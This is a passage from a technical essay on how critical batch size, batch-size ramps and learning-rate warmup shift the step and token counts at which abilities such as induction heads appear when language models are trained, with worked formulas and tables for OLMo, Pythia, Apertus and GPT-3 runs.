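Consider two runs that differ only in batch size, with $B_1$ smaller than $B_2$, and an onset that occurs at the same loss in both. Dividing one run's formula by the other's gives

$$\frac{S_1}{S_2} = \frac{1 + B_c/B_1}{1 + B_c/B_2}, \qquad \frac{E_2}{E_1} = \frac{B_2 + B_c}{B_1 + B_c}.$$

Each ratio lies between 1 and $B_2/B_1$, and their product is exactly $B_2/B_1$. The product holds for any two runs with constant batch sizes, because tokens equal steps times batch size. The lower limit of 1 on each ratio comes from the theory. In well-tuned runs, a larger batch never needs more steps or fewer tokens. Batch size alone therefore makes the larger-batch run earlier in steps and later in tokens.

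If the critical batch size is 1 million tokens, the small-batch run, at 0.5 million tokens per batch, takes $3 S_{\min}$ steps and $1.5 E_{\min}$ tokens. The large-batch run, at 2 million, takes $1.5 S_{\min}$ steps and $3 E_{\min}$ tokens. The runs differ by a factor of 2 in both steps and tokens, so neither axis aligns them better. The table shows the same two runs at other critical batch sizes, calculated from the formulas.

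| Critical batch size (tokens) | Steps, small-batch run ÷ large-batch run | Tokens, large-batch run ÷ small-batch run | Better-aligned axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 1.14 | 3.5 | Steps |
| 1 million | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 10 million | 3.5 | 1.14 | Tokens |

Two runs with batches far above the critical size approach the equal-step case, and two runs with batches far below it approach the equal-token case. The crossover is where the critical batch size $B_c$ equals $\sqrt{B_1 B_2}$, the geometric mean of the two batch sizes, which is about 1.05 million tokens for Open-GPT2 and Pythia.

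In the invented comparison of Open-GPT2 and Pythia, the checkpoints were consistent with Pythia needing between 1.02 and 4 times as many tokens as Open-GPT2. Batch size alone could produce any ratio from 1 to 4, so that result would not be evidence that the two families differ in anything else.

Experiments with more than two batch sizes often report the slope of steps against batch size on logarithmic axes. The formula gives this slope as

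$$\frac{d \ln S}{d \ln B} = -\frac{1}{1 + B/B_c}.$$

The slope for steps is close to −1 for very small batches, −1/2 at the critical batch size and close to 0 for very large ones. The slope for tokens is always exactly 1 higher. With a critical batch size of 1 million tokens, the slope for steps is −0.67 at 0.5 million tokens and −0.33 at 2 million. A single power law can therefore describe the relation only over a limited range of batch sizes. A measured slope of −0.75 for steps would mean that the batch was about a third of the critical size.

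### How large the critical batch size is

In early measurements, McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size grew as the loss fell, often by a factor of ten or more during a run. In their LSTM, it was about 700 tokens early in training and about 100,000 for the run as a whole. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) then fitted the critical batch size of transformers as a power of the loss. In this fit, model size affects the critical batch size only because larger models reach lower losses.

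Later work tied the critical batch size more closely to the amount of training data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, using a context size of 512. When they increased data in proportion to model size, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of the number of parameters. When they held the data fixed, the exponent fell to 0.087. At these rates, an eightfold increase in model size would multiply the critical batch size by about 2.7 if the data grew in proportion, but by only about 1.2 if the data stayed fixed.

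These figures use a stricter definition. Zhang and colleagues start from a batch of 256 sequences, assume that larger batches would ideally save steps in proportion, and look for the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more steps than this ideal. Under their fitted curve, this batch size $B^*$ is related to that of McCandlish and colleagues by

$$B_c = 5\,(B^* - 1.2 \times 256),$$

with both in sequences. A value of 1,000 sequences in their paper corresponds to about 3,460 under the older definition, or 1.8 million tokens. Comparing the two kinds of figure without converting them would give an error of more than a factor of three.

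Bergsma and colleagues kept the older definition but used a different method. For each batch size, they trained models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve of final loss against tokens, and used it to estimate how much data that batch size needed to reach a given loss. $B_c$ grew as the 0.462th power of the minimum data needed, so ten times as much data raised it by a factor of about 2.9. $B_c$ followed a power law in the loss only when they compared models of the same size, or models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The agreement with Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that $B_c$ grows with data, since the two groups used different datasets, learning-rate schedules and definitions.

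These results give a rough estimate of the effect for an onset at about 2 billion tokens. For a 302-million-parameter model, the fit by Zhang and colleagues, which Bergsma and colleagues quote as $22.91\,D^{0.47}$ tokens, gives a critical batch size of 0.54 million tokens. This is about 1.9 million under the older definition. Pythia would then need about 1.65 times as many tokens as Open-GPT2 to reach the onset, while Open-GPT2 would need about 2.4 times as many steps as Pythia. The estimate assumes that the learning rate is well tuned in both families and that the onset follows the loss, so it indicates the size of the effect but should not be used as a correction factor.

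Other training recipes may tolerate larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, the best losses differed by at most 0.004, and the paper concludes that all the batches were below the critical size. For this much data, the fit by Zhang and colleagues would predict 20 percent overhead at a batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. A critical batch size measured with one recipe may therefore be too low or too high for another.

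### Measurements within a single run

Zhang et al. and Bergsma et al. measured the amount of text or number of steps needed to reach a target from the start of training. Merrill, Arora et al. (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at separate points within a run. They started several branches from each of a set of OLMo 1B and 7B checkpoints, varying the batch size and scaling the learning rate to match, and trained each branch for 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one.

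For both models, the critical batch size was near 0 at the start, grew quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues almost certainly mean that the rapid growth happens in the first 50,000 steps, although they write "50k tokens". Fifty thousand tokens is only about 12 documents, fewer than the 64 in their smallest batch, and they list their checkpoints by step. At OLMo 1B's default batch of 512 documents, 50,000 steps is about 105 billion tokens. In the plan for a later run with a growing batch, they put the critical batch size at 2,048 documents by 168 billion tokens and at 4,096 by 503 billion.

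The value near 0 needs some care because the smallest batch at step 0 was 64 documents, or about 0.26 million tokens, and the method cannot return a value below the smallest batch tried. The branches from step 0 also trained for 2 billion tokens, so the value describes that whole period. The next checkpoint was at step 1,000 for the 7B model, or about 4.2 billion tokens, and at step 10,000 for the 1B model, or about 21 billion. The measurements are therefore sparse in the part of training where many of the best-known onsets occur.

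The fixed tolerance of 0.01 also makes the test stricter early in training than late. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 each time the number of tokens doubles. In a branch that starts from an untrained model, a difference of 0.01 then corresponds to about 7 percent more text. At 500 billion tokens, another 2 billion would lower the loss by only about 0.0006, so even a branch that learned nothing could pass. The test may therefore exaggerate how much the critical batch size grows during training.

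This can reconcile the value near 0 with the earlier estimate of 1.9 million tokens. With that critical batch size, a batch of 128 documents would need about 12 percent more text than a batch of 64 over the first 2 billion tokens. The 128-document batch would fail a 7 percent test, so the method would return 64 documents, which would look close to 0 on a chart that extends to 4,096.

### The dispute over the gradient noise scale

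Measuring the gradient noise scale takes much less compute than training at many batch sizes. In a run spread over several GPUs, the software can compare the size of the gradient on one GPU with that of the average gradient across all of them. The difference shows how much noise the averaging removed. If the result were a good estimate of $B_c$, researchers could use a single run, or even stored checkpoints, to predict how batch size affects an onset.

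Merrill and colleagues argue that the noise scale is not a good estimate of the critical batch size. The theory behind it assumes SGD and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language models trained with Adam. When they measured the noise scale at OLMo checkpoints, it was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size from their branched runs. In the 7B model, the two also changed differently over training, so multiplying the noise scale by a constant would not correct the estimate.

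Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, reach a milder conclusion from more than 400 training runs on images and text. Their language models had 22 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens each. The noise scale was again below the critical batch size, with 10, 30 or 50 percent extra text allowed, but not by orders of magnitude. In well-tuned runs, the noise scale ended between 500,000 and 1 million tokens. Aach and colleagues suggest that Merrill and colleagues measured something closer to the "maximum stable batch size", the largest batch from which training can still recover.

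The difference in definition probably explains only part of the disagreement. If the fit by Zhang and colleagues still holds at 503 billion tokens, far beyond their data, the critical batch size would be about 7 million tokens even under their strict definition. Merrill and colleagues found 16.8 million, which is less than three times as large, so their figure does not look orders of magnitude too high. The noise scale may become a worse guide in long runs, or the two groups may have measured it under conditions that differ in some other way.

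The learning rate is one such condition. The noise scale rises when the learning rate is too low for the batch size, because the weights settle closer to a minimum, where the true gradient is small compared with the noise. Aach and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the measured noise scale nearly tenfold. Runs with well-tuned learning rates gave similar values at similar losses, as McCandlish and colleagues had found in 2018. A measurement taken while the learning rate is far from its best value may therefore reflect the learning rate more than the text.

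McCandlish and colleagues claimed only that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, which is too imprecise for dating onsets. With batches of 0.5 and 2 million tokens, raising $B_c$ from 0.1 million to 10 million lowers the expected token ratio from 3.5 to 1.14, which covers most of the possible range from 1 to 4. An estimate of 1 million that could be off by a factor of ten either way would therefore be little help in choosing which axis to use.

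### Early and late onsets

These studies disagree on the exact values, but all except the single comparison at 10.4 billion tokens found that the critical batch size or its proxy rises during training or with more data. McCandlish and colleagues expected this because the true gradient shrinks as the loss levels off, while the variation between examples stays about the same. The variation may also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in OLMo 2 models increases with distance from the initial weights, but that result comes from weights changed at random, and actual training may follow a path with less noise.

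The $B_c$ in the formula for S is an average of $\mathcal{B}$ from the start of training up to the onset, so it is lower for early onsets than for late ones. Early onsets therefore align better in steps, and late onsets in tokens.

Suppose that $B_c$ is 0.1 million tokens for an early onset and 10 million for a late one, and that the two runs again use batches of 0.5 and 2 million tokens. If the early onset comes at step 1,000 (0.5 billion tokens) in the small-batch run, it comes at step 875 (1.75 billion tokens) in the large-batch run. If the late onset comes at step 100,000 (50 billion tokens) in the small-batch run, it comes at about step 28,600 (57 billion tokens) in the large-batch run. Neither axis lines up both onsets, because the later stages of the large-batch run seem to come much too soon on the step axis and its early stages seem delayed on the token axis.

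Two runs by Merrill and colleagues support the prediction for late training. They trained OLMo 1B for 608 billion tokens with a constant batch of 1,024 documents, and again with 4,096. The large-batch run took a quarter as many steps but ended with nearly the same loss, 2.596 compared with 2.606 for the small batch. If both runs were perfectly tuned, the formula would not allow the larger batch to have a lower loss at equal tokens.

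When tokens become a better axis than steps depends on which families are compared. For Open-GPT2 and Pythia, it happens when $B_c$ passes 1.05 million tokens, which is at roughly 0.9 billion training tokens if the fit by Zhang and colleagues is extended slightly below the range of their data. Pythia begins to develop a preference for correct word forms by about 100 million tokens, well before that point, so steps should align this development better. Induction heads may emerge in large models at 3 to 6 billion tokens, which is after that point but not late enough for the token axis to remove most of the effect of batch size.

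### Why a single mechanism may not follow the loss

All these critical batch sizes describe the loss, which averages over every kind of prediction the model makes. The onset of a single mechanism depends on the much smaller set of weights that implement it. McCandlish and colleagues note that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. If the components that build an induction head are noisier than average, the head's onset will have a higher critical batch size than the loss does at that point in training.

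A simple case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a fraction p of the training examples push the weights in the direction that builds a mechanism, each with strength g, and that the others have no effect in that direction. The mean gradient is pg and the variance is p(1 − p)g², so the noise scale for that direction is

$$\frac{p(1-p)g^2}{(pg)^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The noise scale is 999 examples if one example in a thousand is useful, and one example if half of them are. Useful examples for an induction head may be common, because many long documents repeat names and phrases, while a rule for a rare grammatical construction would have far fewer. Two onsets that are close together in one run could therefore move by different amounts when the batch size changes.

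There is some direct evidence that the effect of batch size depends on the direction in parameter space. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that multiplying the batch size by 16 partway through training made the loss worse than in a run that kept small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 0.001 percent of directions where the loss curves most sharply removed up to 59.5 percent of the gap in loss over the next 8 percent of training, while using a random set of directions of the same size barely helped. The paper does not study when mechanisms form, but it suggests that a larger batch can slow learning in a few directions much more than in the rest.

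The formula may also fail during the plateau before an abrupt onset. Until an induction head and the earlier head it relies on have both begun to form, neither improves the predictions much. If the connection between them starts very weak and grows by 1 percent per step, it takes about 463 steps to grow a hundredfold, and at a fixed learning rate this number need not depend on the batch size. Runs with different batch sizes would then reach the onset at the same step, even if their losses at that point matched at equal token counts.

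The limits on the two ratios still hold under most of these complications. If a mechanism follows the same formula with its own critical batch size, its step and token ratios still lie between 1 and $B_2/B_1$. The growing connection is the extreme case, with a step ratio of exactly 1. But we can no longer predict where within the limits an onset will fall.

Researchers can test whether an induction head's onset follows the loss by training otherwise identical models at several batch sizes and plotting the prefix-matching score against the loss instead of against steps or tokens. If the curves coincide, the head forms at the same loss in every run, and the critical batch size for that loss also applies to the head. If they separate, the head's onset depends on batch size differently than the loss does, and researchers have to measure that dependence directly.

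## Batch ramps: runs in which tokens per step change

The formulas so far are for runs with a constant batch size. Many developers raise the batch size partway through training, mainly to save time. This is called a batch ramp or batch size warmup. The critical batch size grows during training, so a batch that would waste text at the start can later save steps while wasting little. A larger batch can also be split across more processors. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model family, describes doubling the number of machines along with the batch size, with little loss of speed per processor.

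Because tokens per step change during a batch ramp, no single number converts the step at which a behaviour first appears into a token count. A ramp can also cause a bend or a drop in a measured curve that is unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### Converting steps to tokens

The number of tokens processed by step S is the sum of all the batch sizes up to that step:

$$D(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} B_i.$$

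If the batch size rises in stages, a plot of tokens against steps consists of straight segments, each steeper than the one before. Suppose that stage k uses batches of $B_k$ tokens and begins after $S_{k-1}$ steps and $D_{k-1}$ tokens. For any step in that stage,

$$D(S) = D_{k-1} + B_k\,(S - S_{k-1}).$$

Developers often give the points of increase in tokens, so the reader first has to find the corresponding steps:

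$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \frac{D_k - D_{k-1}}{B_k}.$$

Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B with a batch ramp. They used batches of 1,024 documents, each 4,096 tokens long, for the first 168 billion tokens, then 2,048 documents until 503 billion, and 4,096 documents until pretraining ended at 608 billion. The table gives the steps calculated from these figures and the token counts that result from the easiest mistake, multiplying the step number by the final batch size.

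| Documents per batch | Tokens per step | Steps in this stage | Last step | True tokens at last step | Last step × final batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4.19 million | 40,054 | 40,054 | 168 billion | 672 billion |
| 2,048 | 8.39 million | 39,935 | 79,989 | 503 billion | 1,342 billion |
| 4,096 | 16.78 million | 6,259 | 86,248 | 608 billion | 1,447 billion |

The mistake places every event in the first stage at four times its true token count. After the last increase, the error stays fixed at 839 billion tokens and shrinks relative to the token count as the run continues, so the relative error is largest for early onsets. Using the average number of tokens per step (total tokens divided by total steps) also gives wrong token counts. The average here is 7.05 million, which puts step 10,000 at 70 billion tokens instead of 42 billion.

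With a constant batch of 1,024 documents, training on the same text would have taken about 145,000 steps, so the ramp reduced the number of steps by 40.5 percent. Merrill and colleagues report 43 percent because they include a further 50 billion tokens of training at the end, during which the learning rate falls to zero. That phase takes 2,980 steps at the ramp's final batch size and 11,921 at 1,024 documents. Including it brings the totals to about 89,200 steps with the ramp and 156,900 without. This is a 43 percent reduction, so the reconstruction agrees with the published figure.

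Some ramps are gradual. Lau, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI raised GPT-3's batch size linearly from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens. If the batch size grows in proportion to the tokens processed, from $B_0$ to $B_1$ over R tokens, it reaches size B at step

$$S = \frac{R}{B_1 - B_0}\,\ln\frac{B}{B_0}.$$

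If R is 12 billion and an induction head forms at 3 billion tokens, the batch size at that point is 824,000 tokens and the step number is about 12,300. Multiplying that step number by 3.2 million would place the head's formation at 39 billion tokens, 13 times the actual count.

The word "linearly" is ambiguous even here, because it could mean linear in tokens or linear in steps. If the batch size grew by an equal amount at each step instead of with each token, the run would pass 3 billion tokens at about step 3,700. A reader who has only a checkpoint's step number therefore needs the training configuration or a log of tokens to convert it to a token count.

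### The ramped OLMo 1B run and its controls

Merrill and colleagues compared a ramped run with two constant-batch controls, which used batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents. They multiplied the ramped run's learning rate by √2 each time the batch size doubled, a common rule for Adam, and used the same rule to set the controls' learning rates. The ramped run therefore began with the settings of the small-batch control and ended with those of the large-batch one. All three runs went through the same final phase of 50 billion tokens, which the paper calls mid-training.

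| Run | Loss after pretraining | Loss after mid-training | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, 1,024 to 4,096 documents | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| Constant, 1,024 documents | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | – |
| Constant, 4,096 documents | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

The ramped run had the lowest training loss at both points, but the small-batch control did better on other measures. Merrill and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to question-answering benchmarks, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. After mid-training, the small-batch control scored 0.9999, the ramped run 1.0076 and the large-batch control 1.0193. The small-batch control was also slightly better on held-out text from the Pile.

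Each schedule had only one run, and Merrill cautions in the Ai2 blog post *Revisiting critical batch size for large-batch OLMo pretraining* that small differences between single runs are weak evidence. The results support the claim that this ramp saved steps with little or no harm to the model, but they are too close to show that it produced a better one.

The comparison with the small-batch control matters most for dating. The two runs ended with similar losses after the same amount of text, although their step counts differed by 40 percent. Tokens are therefore a better axis than steps for comparing them late in pretraining. The published losses do not show whether individual abilities appeared at the same number of tokens in both runs.

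### Which runs used ramps, and when

How a ramp affects an onset depends on when the batch size rises. A dash in the table marks a detail to check with the developer.

| Run | Batch sizes | When the batch size rises | Public intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens | Gradually, over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens | No |
| Nemotron-4 | 384, 768, then 1,152 sequences | After 2.5% and 5% of the tokens | – |
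| Llama 3 405B | 4, 8, then 16 million tokens | After 252 million and about 2.87 trillion tokens | No |
| Apertus 8B | 4.2, then 8.4 million tokens | After 8 trillion of 15 trillion tokens | – |
| Apertus 70B | 8.4, then 16.8 million tokens | After 4.4 trillion of 15 trillion tokens | Yes |
| OLMo 1B, ramped | 4.2, 8.4, then 16.8 million tokens | After 168 and 503 billion tokens | – |

The details for GPT-3, Nemotron-4 and Llama 3 come from Lau and colleagues. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights, and Meta released only finished versions of Llama 3 405B, so outside researchers can't tell when anything happened during either run. They can for Apertus 70B, because its intermediate checkpoints are on separate branches of the model's online repository, according to Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*.

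Both Apertus models process trillions of tokens before the batch size changes. For an onset in the first few billion tokens, a reader can ignore the ramp and multiply the step by the initial batch size, which is 4,194,304 tokens for the 8B model and 8,388,608 for the 70B. Comparing the two models at equal steps is still a mistake, as it is for OPT. GPT-3's ramp, by contrast, covers the period in which induction heads usually form.

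The reported totals can also be used to check the ramp. For Apertus 70B, 4.4 trillion tokens at the first batch size and 10.6 trillion at the second come to 1.16 million steps, close to the reported 1.1 million. For the 8B model, the same calculation gives 2.74 million steps, but *Apertus* lists 2.6 million. Increasing the batch size at 7 trillion tokens would give 2.62 million. Either the stated point of increase is off by about a trillion tokens, or the reported total may be wrong. Any checkpoint from late in the run with a known step and token count would show which.

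Some families not in this table have also used ramps. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists PaLM, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-01 and GLM-4.5, among others. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) also includes OLMo but does not specify which sizes. The token counts in OLMo 2's checkpoint names are enough to date an onset. For other families with public checkpoints, such as BLOOM or Marin, comparing the reported total steps and tokens, as for Pythia, will show whether there was a ramp.

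### How a ramp bends a measured curve

A metric's slope per step equals its slope per token multiplied by the batch size in tokens. If a metric improves at a constant rate per token, its slope per step doubles when the batch size doubles.

Suppose a benchmark score climbs by one percentage point for every 10 billion tokens throughout the ramped OLMo 1B run. Plotted against tokens, the score is a straight line with no onset. Plotted against steps, it gains 0.42 points per 1,000 steps in the first stage, 0.84 in the second and 1.68 in the third. The rule that dates an onset to the sharpest bend would place it at step 79,989, where tokens per step increase for the second time. A researcher who did not know about the ramp could report an abrupt acceleration late in training and look for a mechanism to explain it.

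The steady climb per token is only an approximation, since larger batches use text less efficiently. In the theory of the critical batch size, a doubling multiplies the progress per step by

$$\frac{2(B + \mathcal{B})}{2B + \mathcal{B}},$$

where B is the old batch size and $\mathcal{B}$ is the batch size at which a step makes half the progress of a noise-free one. If the developer doubles the batch when $\mathcal{B}$ is 2B, progress per step rises by half and progress per token falls by a quarter. The curve then bends on both axes, upwards in steps and downwards in tokens. Only when $\mathcal{B}$ is much larger than the batch does the token axis remove the bend entirely.

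### Larger batches in place of learning-rate decay

A batch increase can also lower the loss directly. At a constant learning rate, gradient noise keeps the weights moving around the low-loss region without settling. Lowering the learning rate makes this movement smaller, and so does reducing the noise with a larger batch. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, express the size of the fluctuations under SGD as

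$$g \approx \frac{\eta N}{B},$$

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. Dividing η by five or multiplying B by five has the same effect on g.

To test this, they trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset in three ways. One run divided the learning rate by five at set points, another multiplied the batch size by five at the same points, and the third increased the batch size first and cut the learning rate afterwards. The training losses were almost identical when plotted against passes through the data, and all three dropped sharply at the first two points. In a related comparison, a run with batch increases reached nearly the same accuracy as the original schedule in about 29,000 updates instead of 80,000.

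Those drops complicate dating because they also appeared on the data axis. Replotting a curve against tokens removes a bend caused by the conversion but not a drop caused by lower noise, so a drop that remains on the token axis may still be due to the training schedule.

For Adam, the exchange rate between learning rate and batch size is different. Meterez and colleagues derive it from a simplified optimizer that, like Adam, divides each gradient by its typical size. Below the critical batch size, this typical size comes mostly from noise, so quadrupling the batch halves it and roughly doubles the useful part of each step. Dividing the learning rate by α and multiplying the batch by β gives about the same loss after the same number of tokens as dividing the learning rate by $\alpha\sqrt{\beta}$ without changing the batch. The table applies this to a single doubling.

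| Learning rate when the batch doubles | Equivalent change at a constant batch size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by √2 | None | Ramped OLMo 1B |
| Unchanged | Divided by √2 | Apertus |
| Divided by √2 | Divided by 2 | Seesaw |

In theory, then, Apertus should show some extra fall in loss at its batch increase, while the ramped OLMo 1B run should show none. Neither run fits the theory exactly. Apertus uses AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that also averages gradients over many more steps. In the OLMo experiment, the ramped run's lead over the small-batch control shrank from 0.0166 to 0.0053 once the learning rate reached zero in every run, so part of the earlier lead may have come from lower noise, even though the ramped run had a higher learning rate.

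Meterez and colleagues propose Seesaw, a schedule that divides the learning rate by √2 and doubles the batch size wherever an ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate. They compared it with cosine decay in models of 150 to 600 million parameters. At batch sizes near or below the critical batch size, the loss curves nearly coincided at equal amounts of text, and Seesaw took about 36 percent fewer steps. When the 150-million-parameter model started at four or more times its critical batch size, Seesaw did worse than cosine decay, and the gap grew with batch size.

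This schedule fits the end of training into very few steps. In its idealised form, where the batch grows continuously, a run has completed a fraction sin(πx/2) of its steps after a fraction x of the text. The first half of the text therefore takes 71 percent of the steps, and the last tenth takes 1.2 percent. A change spread evenly over that last tenth would look almost instantaneous when plotted against steps.

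Meterez and colleagues also argue that larger batches can replace learning-rate cuts only up to a point. In their tests, schedules that quadrupled the batch size each time instead of cutting the learning rate did worse. They expect training to diverge if the rule used for the OLMo ramp is applied enough times. The OLMo run doubled its batch size only twice and finished normally, so it does not test that prediction.

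### The catch-up after an increase

Wang and colleagues measured how a language model's loss changes just after the batch grows. In one experiment, they raised the batch of a 1-billion-parameter model from 640 sequences to 1,280, then 1,920, then 2,560. After each increase, the loss fell quickly to the level that a run using the larger batch from the start had reached at the same step. They found the same pattern in a model trained on a trillion tokens.

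Their explanation starts from a model of SGD at a constant learning rate, in which the loss above its minimum is roughly

$$t^{-s} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate, s measures how easy the task is, and σ² is the noise in the data. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, which depends on steps alone. The second is the effect of gradient noise. Two runs at the same step differ only in the second term, and after the batch size increases, the ramped run gradually loses the extra noise from its small-batch phase. When the task is hard, this noise fades much faster than the model learns, so the loss seems to drop to a new curve.

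If the batch size doubles at step 100,000, then by step 110,000 the run has processed only 55 percent as much text as a run that used the larger batch throughout, yet their losses may be almost equal. An ability whose measured score follows the loss would then seem to appear just after the increase. The model may have learned what it needed well before then, while noise in the weights kept the score low. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from before the increase would remove some of that noise. If the averaged model also scores higher, the ability probably predates the increase.

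The derivation does not cover Adam or a falling learning rate, although experiments with cosine decay showed approximately the same catch-up. It also applies only to the loss. An attention pattern such as prefix matching may respond less to noise than the loss does, but the paper does not measure any attention patterns.

The optimizer also takes time to adjust. Adam divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, and just after the batch size increases, v still reflects the noisier gradients from the smaller batches. At the β₂ = 0.95 that Meterez and colleagues use, the contribution of those gradients mostly decays within a few dozen steps. At the common setting of 0.999, this takes a few thousand steps. Merrill and colleagues expected the loss to spike briefly after a change of batch size, so they continued their test runs for 2 billion tokens to let the spike pass. Apertus had no major spikes when its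 batch size doubled. Even so, a checkpoint saved within about 2 billion tokens of an increase is weaker evidence than one saved later, particularly when β₂ is high.

### Checking a change near a batch increase

Analysis should start by marking every batch increase on the plot, in both steps and tokens. If a sudden change occurs at a mark and disappears on the token axis, the conversion between steps and tokens produced it. If it persists on the token axis, possible causes include lower noise and a learning rate change made at the same time. A change far from any mark is much less likely to come from the ramp.

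A ramp with several increases can also help identify the cause of a drop. A drop caused by noise should recur at each increase, as it did in the four-stage run by Wang and colleagues, whereas a new mechanism forms once. The most direct test is to restart training from a checkpoint just before the increase and keep the old batch size. If the change still occurs after a similar amount of text, the batch increase was not needed for it.

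Developers often change other settings at about the same time as the batch size. In the Apertus 70B run, the batch size doubled at 4.4 trillion tokens and the mixture of training text changed at 5 trillion, so the two changes are clearly separated. In the 8B run, the mixture changed at 7 trillion tokens. The reported batch increase came at 8 trillion, but the total number of steps fits an increase at 7 trillion better. If both changes happened at 7 trillion, the checkpoints alone cannot separate their effects.

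Changes in sequence length cause a similar confusion. In Llama 3 405B, the first batch increase came entirely from doubling the sequence length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, while the number of sequences per batch stayed at 1,024. The model then had more context for its predictions, which can lower the training loss without any change in the weights. When the Apertus developers extended their models to longer texts after pretraining, they kept the tokens per batch constant but increased the sequence length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, so the number of sequences per batch in the 8B model fell from 1,024 to 128. Each batch probably held fewer independent documents and so gave a noisier gradient.

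Evaluating every checkpoint on the same text, at one length that all of them support, removes the direct effect of context length from the curve. Any remaining change comes from the weights, though training on longer sequences may have caused it.

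## Learning-rate warmup: early steps that move the model less

Warmup differs from a batch ramp in that it changes how far each step moves the weights rather than how much text the step processes. Neither the step axis nor the token axis measures how far the weights move. Two model families with the same batch size can therefore reach the same early onset at different steps, and after different amounts of text, because one raised its learning rate more slowly.

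### Why developers warm up the learning rate

One explanation is that Adam divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. In the first few steps, v is based on very few gradients, so the resulting update can be badly wrong. *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a German-to-English translation transformer. The training loss stayed around 10 without warmup and fell below 3 with it. Letting Adam collect gradient statistics for 2,000 steps before it changed any weights also prevented the failure, without warmup.

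Unreliable estimates probably can't explain a long warmup on their own. The setting β₂ determines how quickly old gradients lose weight in v. Pythia's recipe uses 0.95, so gradients from more than 100 steps ago contribute less than 1 percent of v. This means v is about as reliable at step 100 as it will ever be, but Pythia's warmup lasts 14 times that long.

Another explanation is that the loss curves too sharply at the start of training for large steps to be safe. In a direction with curvature λ, gradient descent overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ. For Adam, the relevant curvature is the curvature after division by √v. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that this curvature starts very high and falls early in training. It started high even when they computed each gradient from the whole dataset,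 so they dispute that too few samples are the main problem. Warmup gives the curvature time to fall before the learning rate reaches its peak. If the learning rate exceeds the limit anyway, the loss rises briefly and the weights move to a flatter region.

In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) give a theoretical version of this argument. They assume curvature is at most a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum. A learning rate that adapts to this limit rises as the loss falls, much as it does in warmup.

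Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, studied why early updates are too large in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Part of the cause is a correction that Adam applies to its average gradient in the first steps. If successive gradients are random and Adam's averaging setting β₁ is 0.9, the correction makes the first update 4.4 times its normal length and the tenth 1.4 times. But warmup still helped when they used an optimizer whose updates all had the same length. The initial weights are small, so an update of ordinary length changes their direction a lot. Gradients from different examples also agree closely at the start, so a batch's update contains little noise and changes the model's internal representations quickly. Kosson and colleagues note that this agreement amounts to a low critical batch size.

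In their runs with the same peak learning rate, the one without warmup made faster progress at first, but the one with warmup soon overtook it and stayed ahead. A shorter warmup could therefore make an early onset happen sooner but delay a later one.

### Warmup lengths and the onsets inside them

Warmup length has no agreed unit, so the table gives it in steps and tokens where they are known. A dash marks a value to look up in the developer's report or configuration file. Topollai and Choromanska (2026) tuned warmup and peak learning rate together in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, and their best runs have the longest warmups in the table.

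| Runs | Steps | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,430 (1% of the run) | 3.0 billion | He and colleagues |
| GPT-2 124M, main comparison | 250 (5% of the run) | 0.12 billion | Kosson and colleagues |
| Small models for induction heads | – | 1.5 billion | Olsson and colleagues |
| Models for the study of grammar | 10,000 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Best runs at 60M, 100M and 350M | 30,000, 50,000 and 40,000 | – | Topollai and Choromanska |
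| First OLMo | Fixed number, – | – | Topollai and Choromanska |
| OLMo 2, Open-GPT2, OPT | – | – | – |

The missing OLMo values matter because the batches are large. The first OLMo 7B trained on 4.2 million tokens per step, so every 1,000 steps of warmup cover 4.2 billion tokens, more than Pythia's entire warmup.

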